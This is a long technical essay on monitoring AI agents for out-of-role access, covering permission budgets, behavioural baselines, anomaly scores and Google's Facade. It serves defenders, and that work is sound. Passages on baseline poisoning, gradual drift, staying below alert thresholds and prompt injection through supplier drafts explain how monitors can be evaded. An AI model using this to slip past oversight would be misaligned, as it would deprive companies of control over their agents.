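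Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the results are not evidence that it would work in a company. The mechanism's limits on borrowed access also do not prevent all harm, since an agent can copy a file in seconds. But grouping the requests addresses a weakness of case-by-case approval. The paper cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many people are probably not reading them.

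The proposal also relies on agents to economise. An agent sees how many units each option would use and can return a permission early. In another simulated task, an agent that reads the code first and borrows write access only for the repair uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both read and write access for 20 minutes would use 240. Nobody yet knows whether real agents would economise when shown these figures. Yang and colleagues, whom the paper cites, tested 11 models in 544 scenarios and found that 6 of the models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

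For a licence audit, elastic permissions have two advantages over a fixed role. The agent can read code only while it has temporary permission, and each grant leaves a record of what the agent requested and when. If the agent keeps getting the same temporary permission, the system proposes adding it to the starting set, and the owner decides whether to do so. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible work and temporary ones where mistakes would be serious.

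However, the price does not depend on whether the task calls for the access. Suppose that during an ordinary contract review, the agent borrows read access to one private repository. Its session already contains untrusted drafts and sensitive contracts, so the price is 3 units a minute. The paper's example budget refills at 5 units a minute, so the agent could renew the loan every hour until morning without running short. Slow, modest out-of-role access would stay within the budget, and somebody would still have to compare it with the assignment.

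### Does prevention make detection unnecessary?

Noyan puts prevention first partly because a capable agent may learn to evade monitoring. Removing unneeded access also leaves the security team with fewer kinds of access to judge. But a company may still have something to detect even if every agent has exactly the permissions its task requires.

The argument is weaker where permissions are inexact, as they were in Noyan's own test. A company whose agents fail on a fifth of their tasks will be tempted to loosen the controls, and each loosened control increases the access a detector has to monitor.

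Prevention also works only on credentials that the company controls. Parkinson and colleagues assume that everything an agent can do passes through their credential issuer, which they call their most demanding assumption. But a tool may contain its own password, or its server may keep an old token, and the issuer cannot assess or withdraw access that it did not grant.

Even exact permissions can be misused. Kaul and colleagues define a failure of "behavioral governance" as an action that passes the access check but goes against the owner's intent. One of their examples is a refund within an agent's spending limit that should have gone to a manager first. An agent on a genuine licence audit might also copy a product's entire source code when it needed only the licence files. If the code host grants access by repository, permission to read the licence files also lets the agent copy the rest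 of the code.

Kaul and colleagues propose checking each action against the owner's written rules before the agent takes it. This could stop the refund if someone had written a rule that covers it. They have not yet published test results, and they leave prompt injection outside the framework's scope.

The World Economic Forum's template therefore requires companies to have both enforced limits and monitoring for unusual tool use in place before an agent goes live. Blocked requests also give the monitoring team evidence. If the contract-review agent requests access to 22 repositories during a routine review, the issuer can refuse them all, but the company still needs to find out whether a supplier's draft contained a hidden instruction.

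## Learning an agent's normal behaviour from its records

A written profile covers only the work its author thought of, and many agents have no profile. A company can also build a baseline from an agent's past records and compare each new access with it. The 03:00 reads would stand out in this comparison.

### Choosing what to measure

Whoever builds a baseline must decide whose behaviour it describes, which features it summarises, how far back its records go and how to update it with new ones.

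A single baseline for each agent, the obvious choice, mixes the work of all its users. Suppose the contract-review agent handles 200 tasks a day for 20 lawyers, and one of them starts to assign it licence audits. The repository reads for those audits soon become part of the baseline, so similar reads look normal even during another lawyer's routine review. A separate baseline for each pair of agent and user would distinguish the two lawyers' work, but it would have only about ten tasks a day to learn from. A baseline for a peer group has more records but blurs the differences between the group's members.

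Some companies' logs don't separate an agent's activity from an employee's. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports a finding by the vendor Nudge Security that agents often run on the credentials of the employee who set them up. A baseline for such an account mixes the employee's habits with the agent's, so an action that is unusual for one may look normal because the other does it.

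The best features depend on the agent's work. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds produce false alarms or missed detections. It suggests counting outgoing emails and retrievals across customers for a support agent, and code commits and commands for a coding agent. Other features apply to almost any agent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses some that do not name tools, such as the length of a trace, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write data. These still work when a company replaces a tool, but they cannot show whether an agent used the contract store or the code host.

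For the contract-review agent, an invented baseline might look like this:

| Feature | Past 90 days (18,000 tasks) | Task REV-4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems opened | Contract store in every task, standard terms in 94%, code host in none | Contract store and code host |
| Files read | Median of 6 per task; fewer than 20 in 95% of tasks | 9 |
| Share of calls that write | 12% on average | 11% |
| Tasks in the same hour | Usually 5 to 12 | 8 |
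| Requesting user | One of 20 lawyers | One of the same 20 |

Only the systems differ from the past. A baseline of volumes and rates alone would have missed the reads.

The level of detail in a baseline can strongly affect which attacks are caught. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company with 200 employees, 23 software services and 26 types of attack. The detectors missed thefts of large amounts of data that only one system logged, until Canale added a baseline for each account, database table and hour, which caught 29 of 39 such attacks.

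The same simulation shows why baselines are rarely enough on their own. Canale's general baselines covered people, devices and services, and flagged new combinations and volumes far from the average. They detected 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only ten false alarms a day, they detected 7%. The baselines learned from just 12 hours of records, so many harmless events were probably flagged as new. The simulated company also had no AI agents, which may be harder to predict than ordinary services.

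### The AEBA fields and their two windows

Sharif's AEBA draft, which also defines the signed events described earlier, specifies a minimal baseline. It contains:

- the rate of events per minute, with its mean, standard deviation and 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles
- the mix of event categories, such as tool calls, payments and delegations
- the number of different tools the agent uses in a given time
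- the cost of a task in tokens or computing power
- the concentration of payments on a few recipients
- the agent's peer groups
- where relevant, a schedule by hour and weekday.

These fields would barely reflect the 03:00 reads. Opening a contract and reading a repository are both tool calls, and the baseline records how many different tools the agent uses, but not which tools they are or which systems they open. Sharif's scoring method also uses the likelihood that the agent will choose a particular tool, so an implementer would need to store how often the agent uses each one. Those frequencies would not help if the agent reads both systems through one general file-reading tool. The draft allows additional fields, and a company that wants to detect cross-system access needs at least one that records the system or repository being accessed.

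AEBA requires comparing every agent's new behaviour with two baselines for that agent. The short-term baseline covers a rolling window, with a recommended length of 24 hours, and the long-term baseline covers a 90-day reference window. The short-term baseline reflects the agent's current work and helps to find sudden changes. The long-term baseline changes slowly, so it still shows how the agent behaved before a gradual change.

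Suppose someone uses the contract-review agent to copy source code, starting with one repository on the first day, two on the second and so on. On day 30 the agent reads 30 repositories, which looks almost normal against the short-term baseline because the count has risen by only one a day. But the 90-day average is about five, because the agent read no repositories on 60 of those days. AEBA therefore treats a large divergence between the two baselines as a signal in its own right.

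Legitimate work also makes the windows diverge. A licence audit can raise the day's repository reads from zero to 40, and on a Monday morning the 24-hour window contains mostly Sunday's work. A small sample also varies more by chance than a large one. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation of 17 agents, using a monitor that checked for changes in the agents' recorded reasoning. When the threshold was set by a common method, splitting the baseline sample in half and comparing the halves, the monitor flagged about 90% of the most closely controlled agents even though their behaviour had not changed. The false flags disappeared when the threshold was set using samples that matched those the monitor would receive in use. A company comparing one day with 90 should therefore first check how much ordinary single days differ from the 90-day average.

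Many companies may not have 90 days of usable records. In a November survey of 900 senior technology leaders, reported in Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), only one in eight organisations could fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier. A baseline needs less detail, since daily counts are enough for many features, but somebody has to keep those counts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current frameworks for running agents do not maintain baselines across sessions.

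### Amazon's rolling baselines

AWS's advice differs from AEBA mainly in how it handles time. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis. A weekly window suits an agent that developers are still changing, and a monthly or longer one suits a stable agent. AWS advises against freezing the baseline at deployment, because a frozen baseline "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

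The suggested measurements include how often the agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes, how often it passes a task to a person and how many tasks it completes. Most of these concern the quality of the agent's work, and would help a company notice that the contract-review agent had started to give up on difficult drafts. Only the tool frequencies have much to do with out-of-role access.

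AWS is right that a frozen baseline goes stale, but rolling updates also absorb misuse that lasts long enough. After seven days of nightly repository reads, every night in a weekly window includes them. AWS wants its method to detect gradual shifts, yet neither of its two guidance pages calls for a second, slower baseline like AEBA's. A company could easily combine the two by using AWS's rolling window for daily alerts and keeping an older baseline for comparison. Neither AWS nor Sharif provides test results for the recommended window lengths.

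Rare but legitimate work is a problem for both. If the contract-review agent does a licence audit every six months, even a 90-day window will exclude the previous audit. Pogorelec reports a similar problem with human users, described by a security leader in healthcare. An authorised user might access the systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year, so a detector that treats long absences as suspicious will flag the user's return. A longer window would help, but it would also include behaviour from jobs the agent no longer does. Linking the access to an approved assignment solves the problem more directly.

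### An agent with no history

An agent has no records on its first day, so every access is new. The company can create records by running the agent on sample tasks before launch. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *AgentGuardian* on two publicly available applications, a research assistant and an IT support tool. They ran each application 60 times on legitimate inputs and recorded which tools the agents called, in what order, with what inputs and at what hours. Their system derived rules from these records, and they tested the rules on 80 further legitimate inputs and 20 bad ones.

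The rules caught 18 of the 20 bad inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 legitimate ones. They also flagged another 6 legitimate runs in which the agent made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues reasonably do not count these as false rejections, but an analyst would still have received 14 alerts from 80 harmless requests. The test was also small, and some of the bad inputs were crude, including a misspelt email address and an open request to list all the users on a network.

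Sixty sample runs were too few to cover all legitimate work, and half of the false rejections came from workflows missing from those runs. With only ten runs, the rules accepted practically any text. One of the published rules still looks too loose. Abaev and colleagues describe it as limiting an agent to text files in two folders, but the pattern as printed has a third alternative that matches any path without spaces, so it also admits text files from other folders.

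A peer group is another substitute. If the company's Paris office gets its own contract-review agent, the records of the London agent give a fair idea of what to expect. As the new agent builds up a history, the company can gradually give that history more weight. A common statistical method is to calculate

expected rate = (n × own rate + k × group rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of tasks the new agent has completed and k determines how long the group's influence lasts. Suppose the group opens the code host in 1% of tasks, the new agent has completed 100 tasks without opening it, and k is 100. The expected rate is then 0.5%. After 900 tasks without a repository read, it falls to 0.1%.

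The method depends on the choice of peer group. AEBA defines a peer group as agents that share a purpose, deployment, framework or role. The contract-review agent might share a framework with 40 coding agents, and reading repositories at 03:00 would look normal in that group because almost all of them do it. Grouping it with all legal agents can cause the same problem if one of them is a licence-audit agent that reads repositories. A group can also be too uniform. If ten copies of one agent share the leftover search setting that lists repositories every night, none of them will stand out from the group.

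AEBA requires a recognised authority to sign a group's member list, along with the group's purpose and the dates the list is valid. This prevents an agent from claiming membership in a more permissive group, but the authority can still put an agent in the wrong group. To depend less on any one grouping, *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating intrusions, compares a suspicious item both with harmless items of the same label and with the item whose behaviour is most similar. Under its instructions, a mismatch with the similar item is not proof by itself.

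If an agent has no close peers, a declared profile can serve as its first baseline. The profile also helps check the peer group. For example, source code is outside a contract reviewer's role even if many of its supposed peers read it.

### Legitimate drift

An agent's normal behaviour can change for good reasons. The legal department may start sending licence audits to the contract-review agent, or a developer may add a search tool that covers more systems. A new model or a new line in the agent's standing instructions, such as "always check the technical annexes", can also change its behaviour. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o mini in their two applications, the number of legitimate runs that failed because of the model's own mistakes rose from 6 to 37.

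Sometimes the company does not know that the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update model weights and safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who used ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

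Deployment records help separate such changes from misuse. In AEBA, the runtime signs an event whenever someone deploys code, updates a dependency or changes the model version. The system raises a signal if an agent's behaviour shifts abruptly without a preceding event of this kind. AWS similarly advises teams to display anomalies alongside deployments. Narayanan and Nagaraj would also record a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions and regularly ask the provider which model version is running. A version change could suspend the agent's approval, and the most closely controlled agents would need a baseline of at least 500 recorded samples of their reasoning.

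A deployment record can show that an update came shortly before the agent's behaviour changed, but the analyst still has to judge whether the update could have caused that behaviour. A new model might plausibly open more contracts per review, but it is a weaker explanation for reading a billing system's source code. Comparing copies of the agent can help. If all ten copies started reading repositories within an hour of the update, the update is the likely cause, whereas if only one did, its task deserves a closer look. A matching record should not close the case automatically, because the update itself may be malicious, for example if an attacker has tampered with one of the agent's add-on tools.

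Changes of assignment are harder to trace because they involve no deployment. They are recorded in the legal department's work list, which the monitoring system may not receive. Conversely, an agent that uses its creator's credentials may keep the same access after the creator moves to another role, according to Help Net Security. Its behaviour then matches its baseline, although the creator no longer has the job that justified the access.

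Software can do part of this sorting. *MCPShield* (2026), a defence for agents that use outside tool servers, has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how far each server's behaviour has drifted, based on a summary of its earlier and recent behaviour. The model's instructions list new internet addresses and a different number of tools as changes that can be harmless. The approach resembles AEBA's two windows but adds a judgement about the kind of change.

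### Baseline poisoning

In baseline poisoning, an attacker gradually shifts what a detector treats as normal. The attacker keeps each step small enough to avoid an alert, and each accepted step becomes part of the baseline for the next. The source-code theft that grew by one repository a day would work this way.

A monitor that learns from a shorter history is easier to poison. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance against an idealised attacker who could plan every step. The monitor did worse with a shorter history because the attacker needed less time to shift the values it accepted. Those values moved steadily in one direction, which left a trace of the attack. Contract-review agents produce different data, but the same trend would be visible in the number of repositories they access each day.

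AEBA's main safeguards are the 90-day reference and the comparison with a peer group. Signed events also make it harder to insert false records into an agent's history, and Sharif forbids showing agents the alert thresholds, so that a compromised agent cannot easily stay just below them. All of these safeguards have limits. If the thief in the example levels off at 30 repositories a day, then about four months after the first read the 90-day window contains only days with 30 reads, and the divergence disappears. The peer group comparison still helps, unless the attacker has also influenced the group's other members.

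A company can also keep doubtful records out of the baseline. Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs automatically or having IT staff review them. Automatic exclusion works against one-off accidents, but an attacker can evade it by repeating the same action. Human review is safer, especially for the first access to a new system. A copy of the baseline saved at the agent's launch would also show how far its behaviour had moved since then, even if that copy were too old for daily alerts.

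### When the baseline includes the excess

A baseline learned from an agent that routinely uses more access than its job requires will treat the excess as normal and so fail to flag it. AgentGuardian's method assumes that nothing improper happens during the sample runs, and Sharif acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect malicious behaviour that is "permanently within baseline". *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, describes a related weakness in conventional detection methods, which lose sensitivity when unusual behaviour persists.

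Excess access appears to be common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. Cequence sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in reporting such a gap, but the two answers are still hard to reconcile.

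The problem is narrower than these figures suggest, because a baseline records the access an agent uses, not the access it holds. For months, the contract-review agent had permission to read the code host but never used it, so its baseline contained no repository reads and the 03:00 entry stood out. If a leftover search setting had been listing repositories every night, the reads might have gone unnoticed.

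Fixing this requires information from outside the records. Before accepting a new baseline, the agent's owner can compare it with the declared profile and explain every system that appears only in the baseline. For the contract-review agent, this would take a few minutes and reveal the nightly listing of repositories. The owner could then remove the access or, if it was useful, add it to the profile.

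### The November 2026 survey

Many security teams have not got this far. On 5 November 2026, Abnormal AI published the survey mentioned earlier. It covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*. Abnormal AI's announcement and Geller's *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (2026) both put the share who answered "not at all effective" at 46%. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, a figure that probably comes from a different question.

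Other answers in the same survey were more confident, with 87% saying that their security teams had put behavioural baselines mostly or fully into operation. According to Pogorelec's summary, 76.2% kept baselines for users' sign-ins but only about half kept them for AI agents, which helps to explain the contrast. Yet about 72% considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people. They may have been thinking of backup programs and similar software with fixed routines.

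Abnormal AI sells products for this problem, but the obstacles in its survey are believable. One software company's security chief mentioned AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team could see the network traffic but might not be able to tell which agent had caused it, let alone compare that agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI told IT Brew that many companies deployed agents before they had controls or a complete list of their agents. Titus recommends starting with that list and giving each agent an owner, who should then help define what is normal for it.

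## Scoring access to a system the agent does not usually use

The contract-review agent had completed 18,000 tasks without opening the code host before it read from it at 03:00. Agents often open new resources, so novelty alone is a poor reason to alert an analyst. A monitoring system therefore gives each access an anomaly score and reports the highest ones. Simple scores use a few signals that are easy to count, while more elaborate ones estimate how well a resource fits the role of whoever opened it.

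### First use, failures, volume and sensitivity

A first-use rule keeps a list of what an agent has opened and flags anything not on it. If the list records whole systems, the rule flags the agent's first repository read but misses later ones, because the code host is now on the list. If it records individual files, an agent that reviews 200 new supplier drafts a day causes 200 alerts a day.

Failed attempts can show that someone is testing what a stolen token can access. They don't help detect the 03:00 reads, which succeeded, and they often have harmless causes, such as the agent lacking permission to read the archive of earlier contracts.

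Volume rules detect bulk copying. *GitHub anomalous number of repositories cloned by user*, a rule from the monitoring company Datadog, flags a GitHub member who clones (copies) an unusual number of repositories. Datadog warns that cloning is likely to jump when new staff join. Coding agents could cause such jumps every day, since many make a fresh copy of a repository for each task. A volume rule also misses a thief who copies only one repository.

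Microsoft's data-protection product, Purview, uses the sensitivity of data as a signal. According to a March 2026 notice from Microsoft, Purview automatically sets up a "Risky Agents" policy, which companies can delete. Nathalia Borges of Microsoft, answering questions on Emily Perina's event page (2026), explained that Purview compares an agent's responses, data access and sharing with the policy's indicators and with behavioural baselines, then combines the results into a risk score. Sensitivity shows how much harm an access could do, but an agent's job may require access to sensitive data, as when the contract-review agent reads confidential contracts all day. Sensitivity is therefore more useful for deciding which alerts to read first than for raising them.

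### Microsoft's detections for agents

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, builds a baseline for each registered agent and marks an agent as risky when it behaves suspiciously. Microsoft lists six detections:

| Detection | What triggers it | Would the 03:00 reads trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it does not usually access | Perhaps, if the agent requested a separate token for the code host |
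| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | No, it signed in once |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to access resources without authorisation | No, the code host delivered the files |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user already flagged as risky | No, it ran unattended |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms that the agent is compromised | Only after an investigation |
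| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | Only if the reads were part of a known pattern |

The unfamiliar-resource detection fits the example best, but it could miss the agent's access to the code host. In the log rows joined earlier, the agent used one token for both the contract store and the code host. An identity provider that issued such a token would have recorded one ordinary sign-in, and might have no record that the token was also used on the code host. Even with a separate token for each system, the provider's records would probably show only that the agent had used the code host, not which repository it had read.

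The detections also come late. As of May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described all six as "offline", meaning Entra calculates them after the event. Microsoft says offline detections in Entra take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. A company can measure its own delay because Microsoft's log of agent risks records the times of the activity and its detection separately.

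In October 2026 Microsoft announced Dynamic Agent Risk. JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) describes it as evaluating agents' behaviour continuously. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, the system is meant to combine tool calls, the origin and sensitivity of data, and the agent's identity, and check whether actions still match the user's intentions. This would suit the 03:00 reads much better than a count of sign-ins. But Clubic describes parts of the system as plans, and the announcement does not show that the six existing detections now run in real time.

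### MITRE's analytic for private repositories

A detection rule at the code host can use the repository's name and the account's role. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, outlines such a rule in *Detecting Bulk or Anomalous Access to Private Code Repositories via SaaS Platforms* (2025). The rule flags bulk or unusual downloads from private repositories by non-developer or privileged accounts. These downloads often follow an unusual sign-in, such as one from an unfamiliar place.

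The company must set four values: the number of repositories opened in a short time, the roles expected to use repositories, the distance at which a sign-in location becomes suspicious, and the repositories that count as sensitive. MITRE's example for the first is ten or more repositories in under five minutes. The contract-review agent's single read is far below that, and so is the activity of the simulated agent described by Parkinson and colleagues, which opened one private repository a minute.

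The list of expected roles is more useful here. Legal agents are not developers, so a company could flag any legal agent that opens a private repository, whatever the volume. This would catch the 03:00 reads from the first night. It would also flag every licence audit unless somebody wrote an exception. The company would need similar lists for its payroll system, its sales database and every other system. A statistical score can learn such lists from the access logs.

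### Rarity and lift

Rarity is the obvious statistical score, but many legitimate accesses are rare. Suppose a company's systems log 1,000,000 accesses, 50,000 of them by the legal department's agents. The engineers keep licence texts and lists of software components in one repository for auditors. That repository receives 400 accesses, 300 of them by legal agents. The other repositories together receive 199,600 accesses, 10 of them by legal agents.

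A score based on rarity would rank the repositories in the wrong order. The licence repository receives 0.04% of all accesses and the other repositories 20%, so the licence repository would look more suspicious, although it is the one that legal agents have a reason to open. Counting only the legal agents' own accesses doesn't solve the problem. The licence repository makes up just 0.6% of those, so a rule that flagged anything below 1% would flag every audit.

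A better measure is lift, which compares how often a role uses a resource with how often it would do so if roles made no difference:

lift = P(a,c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Here a is the resource accessed and c is the role. P(a,c) is the share of all accesses in which that role opens that resource, P(a) is the resource's share of all accesses, and P(c) is the role's share. For legal agents and the licence repository, the lift is 0.0003 / (0.0004 × 0.05) = 15, so legal agents open this repository 15 times as often as they would if access did not depend on role.

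| Resource | All accesses | By legal agents | Expected if roles made no difference | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence repository | 400 | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| All other repositories | 199,600 | 10 | 9,980 | about 0.001 |
| Code host as a whole | 200,000 | 310 | 10,000 | 0.031 |

A lift far below 1 is suspicious, and a lift above 1 is not. The read of "billing-engine" belongs to the second row, with a lift of about 0.001. The code host as a whole is too coarse a unit for calculating lift, because the billing code and the licence texts would both get 0.031, and an approved audit would look as suspicious as the 03:00 reads.

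The role can also be too broad. If a specialised audit agent made all 300 reads, opening the licence repository would still look normal for the contract-review agent, with a lift of 15, because both are legal agents.

Finer units have less data. If a repository has 20 accesses in total, the expected number by legal agents is one, so finding none means very little. A company with thousands of small repositories and hundreds of agents would have a mostly empty table, so it needs a way to learn from similar resources and roles.

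### How Facade represents an access

Google has used such a method to detect insider threats since 2018, in a system called Facade. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues first described the system in *Facade* (2024), and a peer-reviewed version by Kantchelian and colleagues appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. Facade scores people, not AI agents, but it is the most thoroughly tested system of its kind, and its method might work for agents too.

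Facade describes the two sides of an access separately. It describes the resource by the people who used it before. If Ana made 60 of the 100 earlier reads of a document and Ben made 40, the document's description is "Ana 0.6, Ben 0.4". Facade ignores what the document contains and whether the user viewed it or shared it.

Facade describes an employee mainly by their colleagues: people they meet with, people whose code they review or who review theirs, and people with the same manager or cost centre. Small meetings count for more than large ones. Facade also uses the employee's type of job and length of employment. Google updates this information daily, so the description changes when an employee changes teams, without retraining the model.

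Neural networks then turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. One network handles people, and three others handle documents, database tables, and requests to internal websites and services. The networks learn to place a person close to the resources that similar people use. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the person's embedding and the resource's, which in Facade runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match.

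This representation avoids the choice between coarse and fine units. Facade can score documents separately and still get sensible results for rarely used ones, because the few earlier readers of such a document have colleagues whose habits the model was trained on. Google leaves out the first access to a resource, which Facade cannot score because there are no earlier readers, and any resource that more than 2,000 people open in a day.

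### Training on mismatched pairs

Google has far too few known insider attacks to train a model on, so Facade learns from ordinary logs, which its developers assume to be almost entirely harmless. Suppose Alice opens a sales report and Bob opens a chip design. The training program swaps the files in these two real pairs to create two artificial ones, Alice with the chip design and Bob with the sales report, and the model learns to give the artificial pairs higher scores than the real ones. Google used a year of logs, about ten billion accesses after removing near-duplicates, and ten artificial pairs for each real one.

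Some artificial pairs are plausible, such as when Alice and Bob work on the same team. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter in the long run, because the model ends up ranking accesses by lift. In the invented company, for example, 300 of the 1,000,000 real pairs combine a legal agent with the licence repository. After random swapping, about 20 would. If the training data contained equal numbers of real and artificial pairs, this combination would be real about 94% of the time. For legal agents and the other repositories, there would be 10 real pairs and about 9,980 artificial ones, so the combination would be artificial 99.9% of the time.

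A combination appears among the real pairs with frequency P(a,c) and among the artificial pairs with frequency P(a) × P(c). The best score for it depends only on the lift, P(a,c) / (P(a) × P(c)), and falls as the lift rises. The proof covers a simplified case with a finite number of resources and roles. A real model has limited data and uses a somewhat different measure of error, so it only approximates this ranking.

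The method can also fail completely if the two descriptions share irrelevant information. If both contained the user's name, the model could recognise every real pair by checking that the names matched. It would be almost perfectly accurate in training but then give every real access, including an attack, a score of 0. Kantchelian and colleagues call this shortcut learning and warn that browser details, sign-in cookies and timestamps can cause it. Anyone adapting the method to agents would have to watch for session and task identifiers, which could easily end up in both descriptions.

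### Filtering common events and grouping by person

With billions of accesses, even a good model gives some harmless ones a high score. Facade removes many of these by checking whether two people with similar colleagues opened similar resources at about the same time. If they did, they probably had a shared business reason, so Facade discards the access despite its high score. An attacker could exploit this only by controlling several accounts, which Google assumes is much harder than controlling one.

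Each remaining score still applies to a single access. Analysts found it tiring to jump between unrelated people, and reviewing enough single accesses would have been too expensive. Facade therefore combines each person's accesses from the past seven days. It clusters accesses to similar resources, then adds up the highest score from each cluster.

Counting each cluster of similar requests only once keeps repetition from inflating an employee's total. Suppose one employee opens an unfamiliar repository, with a score of 0.9, and a payroll table, with a score of 0.8. Another loads an internal web page that sends 60 similar requests in the background, each with a score of 0.2. With clusters, the first employee's total is 1.7 and the second's is 0.2. Adding up every score would be simpler, but it would raise the second total to 12 and leave the first at 1.7. If the scores were averaged, an attacker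 could lower the result by doing a lot of ordinary work. With clusters, extra work should not lower the total, although Kantchelian and colleagues concede that exceptions are possible.

### Google's test

Google tested Facade on 15 employees who volunteered to act as insider attackers. For two weeks they looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, using the access they already had. They chose among four targets: a media platform's finances and algorithms, an unreleased hardware product, AI research and security research. Nobody told them which files to open or how to search. Investigators later identified 980 events in Facade's records as part of the attacks. The records also contained the normal activity of a company with more than 100,000 employees.

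The headline results are false positive rates below 0.01% for finding attackers and as low as 0.0003% for single events. Both are impressive, but they come with low recall:

| What analysts review | False positive rate | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| The top 3 events in every million | Below 0.0003% | 1 of the 980 attack events (0.1%) |
| The top 1 in 100,000 | About 0.001% | 4 of the 980 (0.4%), all aimed at the hardware product |
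| The top 1 in 10,000 | About 0.01% | Almost 10% of the 307 hardware-product events, and events from three of the four targets |
| The 10 highest-ranked people each day | Below 0.01% of the workforce per day | 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers (20–27%) |

The figure of 0.0003% thus describes only the attack event that Facade ranked highest. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that low recall for events is acceptable because one discovery can lead investigators to the rest. Many attack events were also innocuous on their own, such as looking up a colleague in the company directory. This is a good defence of the results in the first three rows, but not of those in the last, where 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers went unnoticed. For the test, the researchers also assumed that analysts recognise an attack whenever they review one.

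Facade probably had low precision in the sense used here, although the paper calls it a high-precision system. Ten reviews a day for two weeks make about 140 reviews, of which 3 or 4 (2–3%) would have reached an attacker. The reviews may still be worthwhile, because ten a day is manageable and simpler ways of combining scores needed far more reviews to find as many attackers.

Without the filter for common events, Facade performed worst on requests to internal websites and services. The filter also helped most with these requests, cutting the false positive rate needed to find the highest-scoring attack events by a factor of more than 20. The improvement was nearly twofold for database tables, and there was none for documents. Kantchelian and colleagues suspect that Facade was weak on website requests because it identifies many sites only by host name, although it uses more specific identifiers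 for well-known internal sites, such as the ticket number in the issue tracker. This is the same difficulty as in the example of "the code host", here observed in a real company.

A model trained on data that ended a year before the exercise did about as well as one trained on recent data in the range where detection happened. Facade also tolerated some poisoning. It still found attack events among the top 1 in 100,000 when its training data included up to four copies of the attack events labelled as normal, but it did worse than chance with 256 or more copies.

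### Replacing meetings and code reviews

Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to service accounts or AI agents, because it describes people by their coworkers. The contract-review agent, for example, attends no meetings and has no manager in the personnel system. The researchers believe that training on mismatched pairs could work for agents, but they consider the choice of features an open question.

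The part of the method that describes the repository needs little change. The code host logs a repository's earlier users whether they are people or agents, so "billing-engine" would still be recognisable as something that billing engineers use. Describing the agent is harder because it has no colleagues, but at least four kinds of information could take their place.

The contract-review agent could be compared with the colleagues of its owner, the head of commercial contracts. They hardly ever open the billing code, so the agent's 03:00 reads would get a high score. But if a central IT team owns all the company's agents, this comparison would not distinguish between them. Owners also change for reasons unrelated to an agent's work. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) reports that Entra can automatically transfer an agent's human sponsorship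 when the sponsor leaves the organisation. If the new sponsor worked in another department, the agent's normal work might suddenly look suspicious. The department the agent serves is probably a more stable basis for comparison than its owner.

When an agent works for a particular lawyer, the system could score its access using that lawyer's colleagues, meetings and reviews, exactly as Facade does. This would be the easiest adaptation, and it would detect an agent that opens files the lawyer would never open. It would miss an agent that leaves its own role but stays within the lawyer's. For example, a lawyer who also handles dismissals might ask an agent to review a contract. If the agent reads personnel files, the access fits the lawyer's role but not the assignment. The method also depends on having a requesting user, which an unattended agent may lack.

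**Peer agents.** Agents with the same purpose show what is normal for a role, though the problems with choosing a peer group described earlier still apply. Training is also harder because a company may run many copies of one agent. If copies of the contract-review agent make half of all accesses, a quarter of the randomly swapped pairs will match one copy with another copy's work, so those pairs are not real mismatches. Facade tolerated an error rate of 5% and even seemed to benefit from it, but 25% is much higher. Treating all copies as one agent when creating the pairs would avoid the problem.

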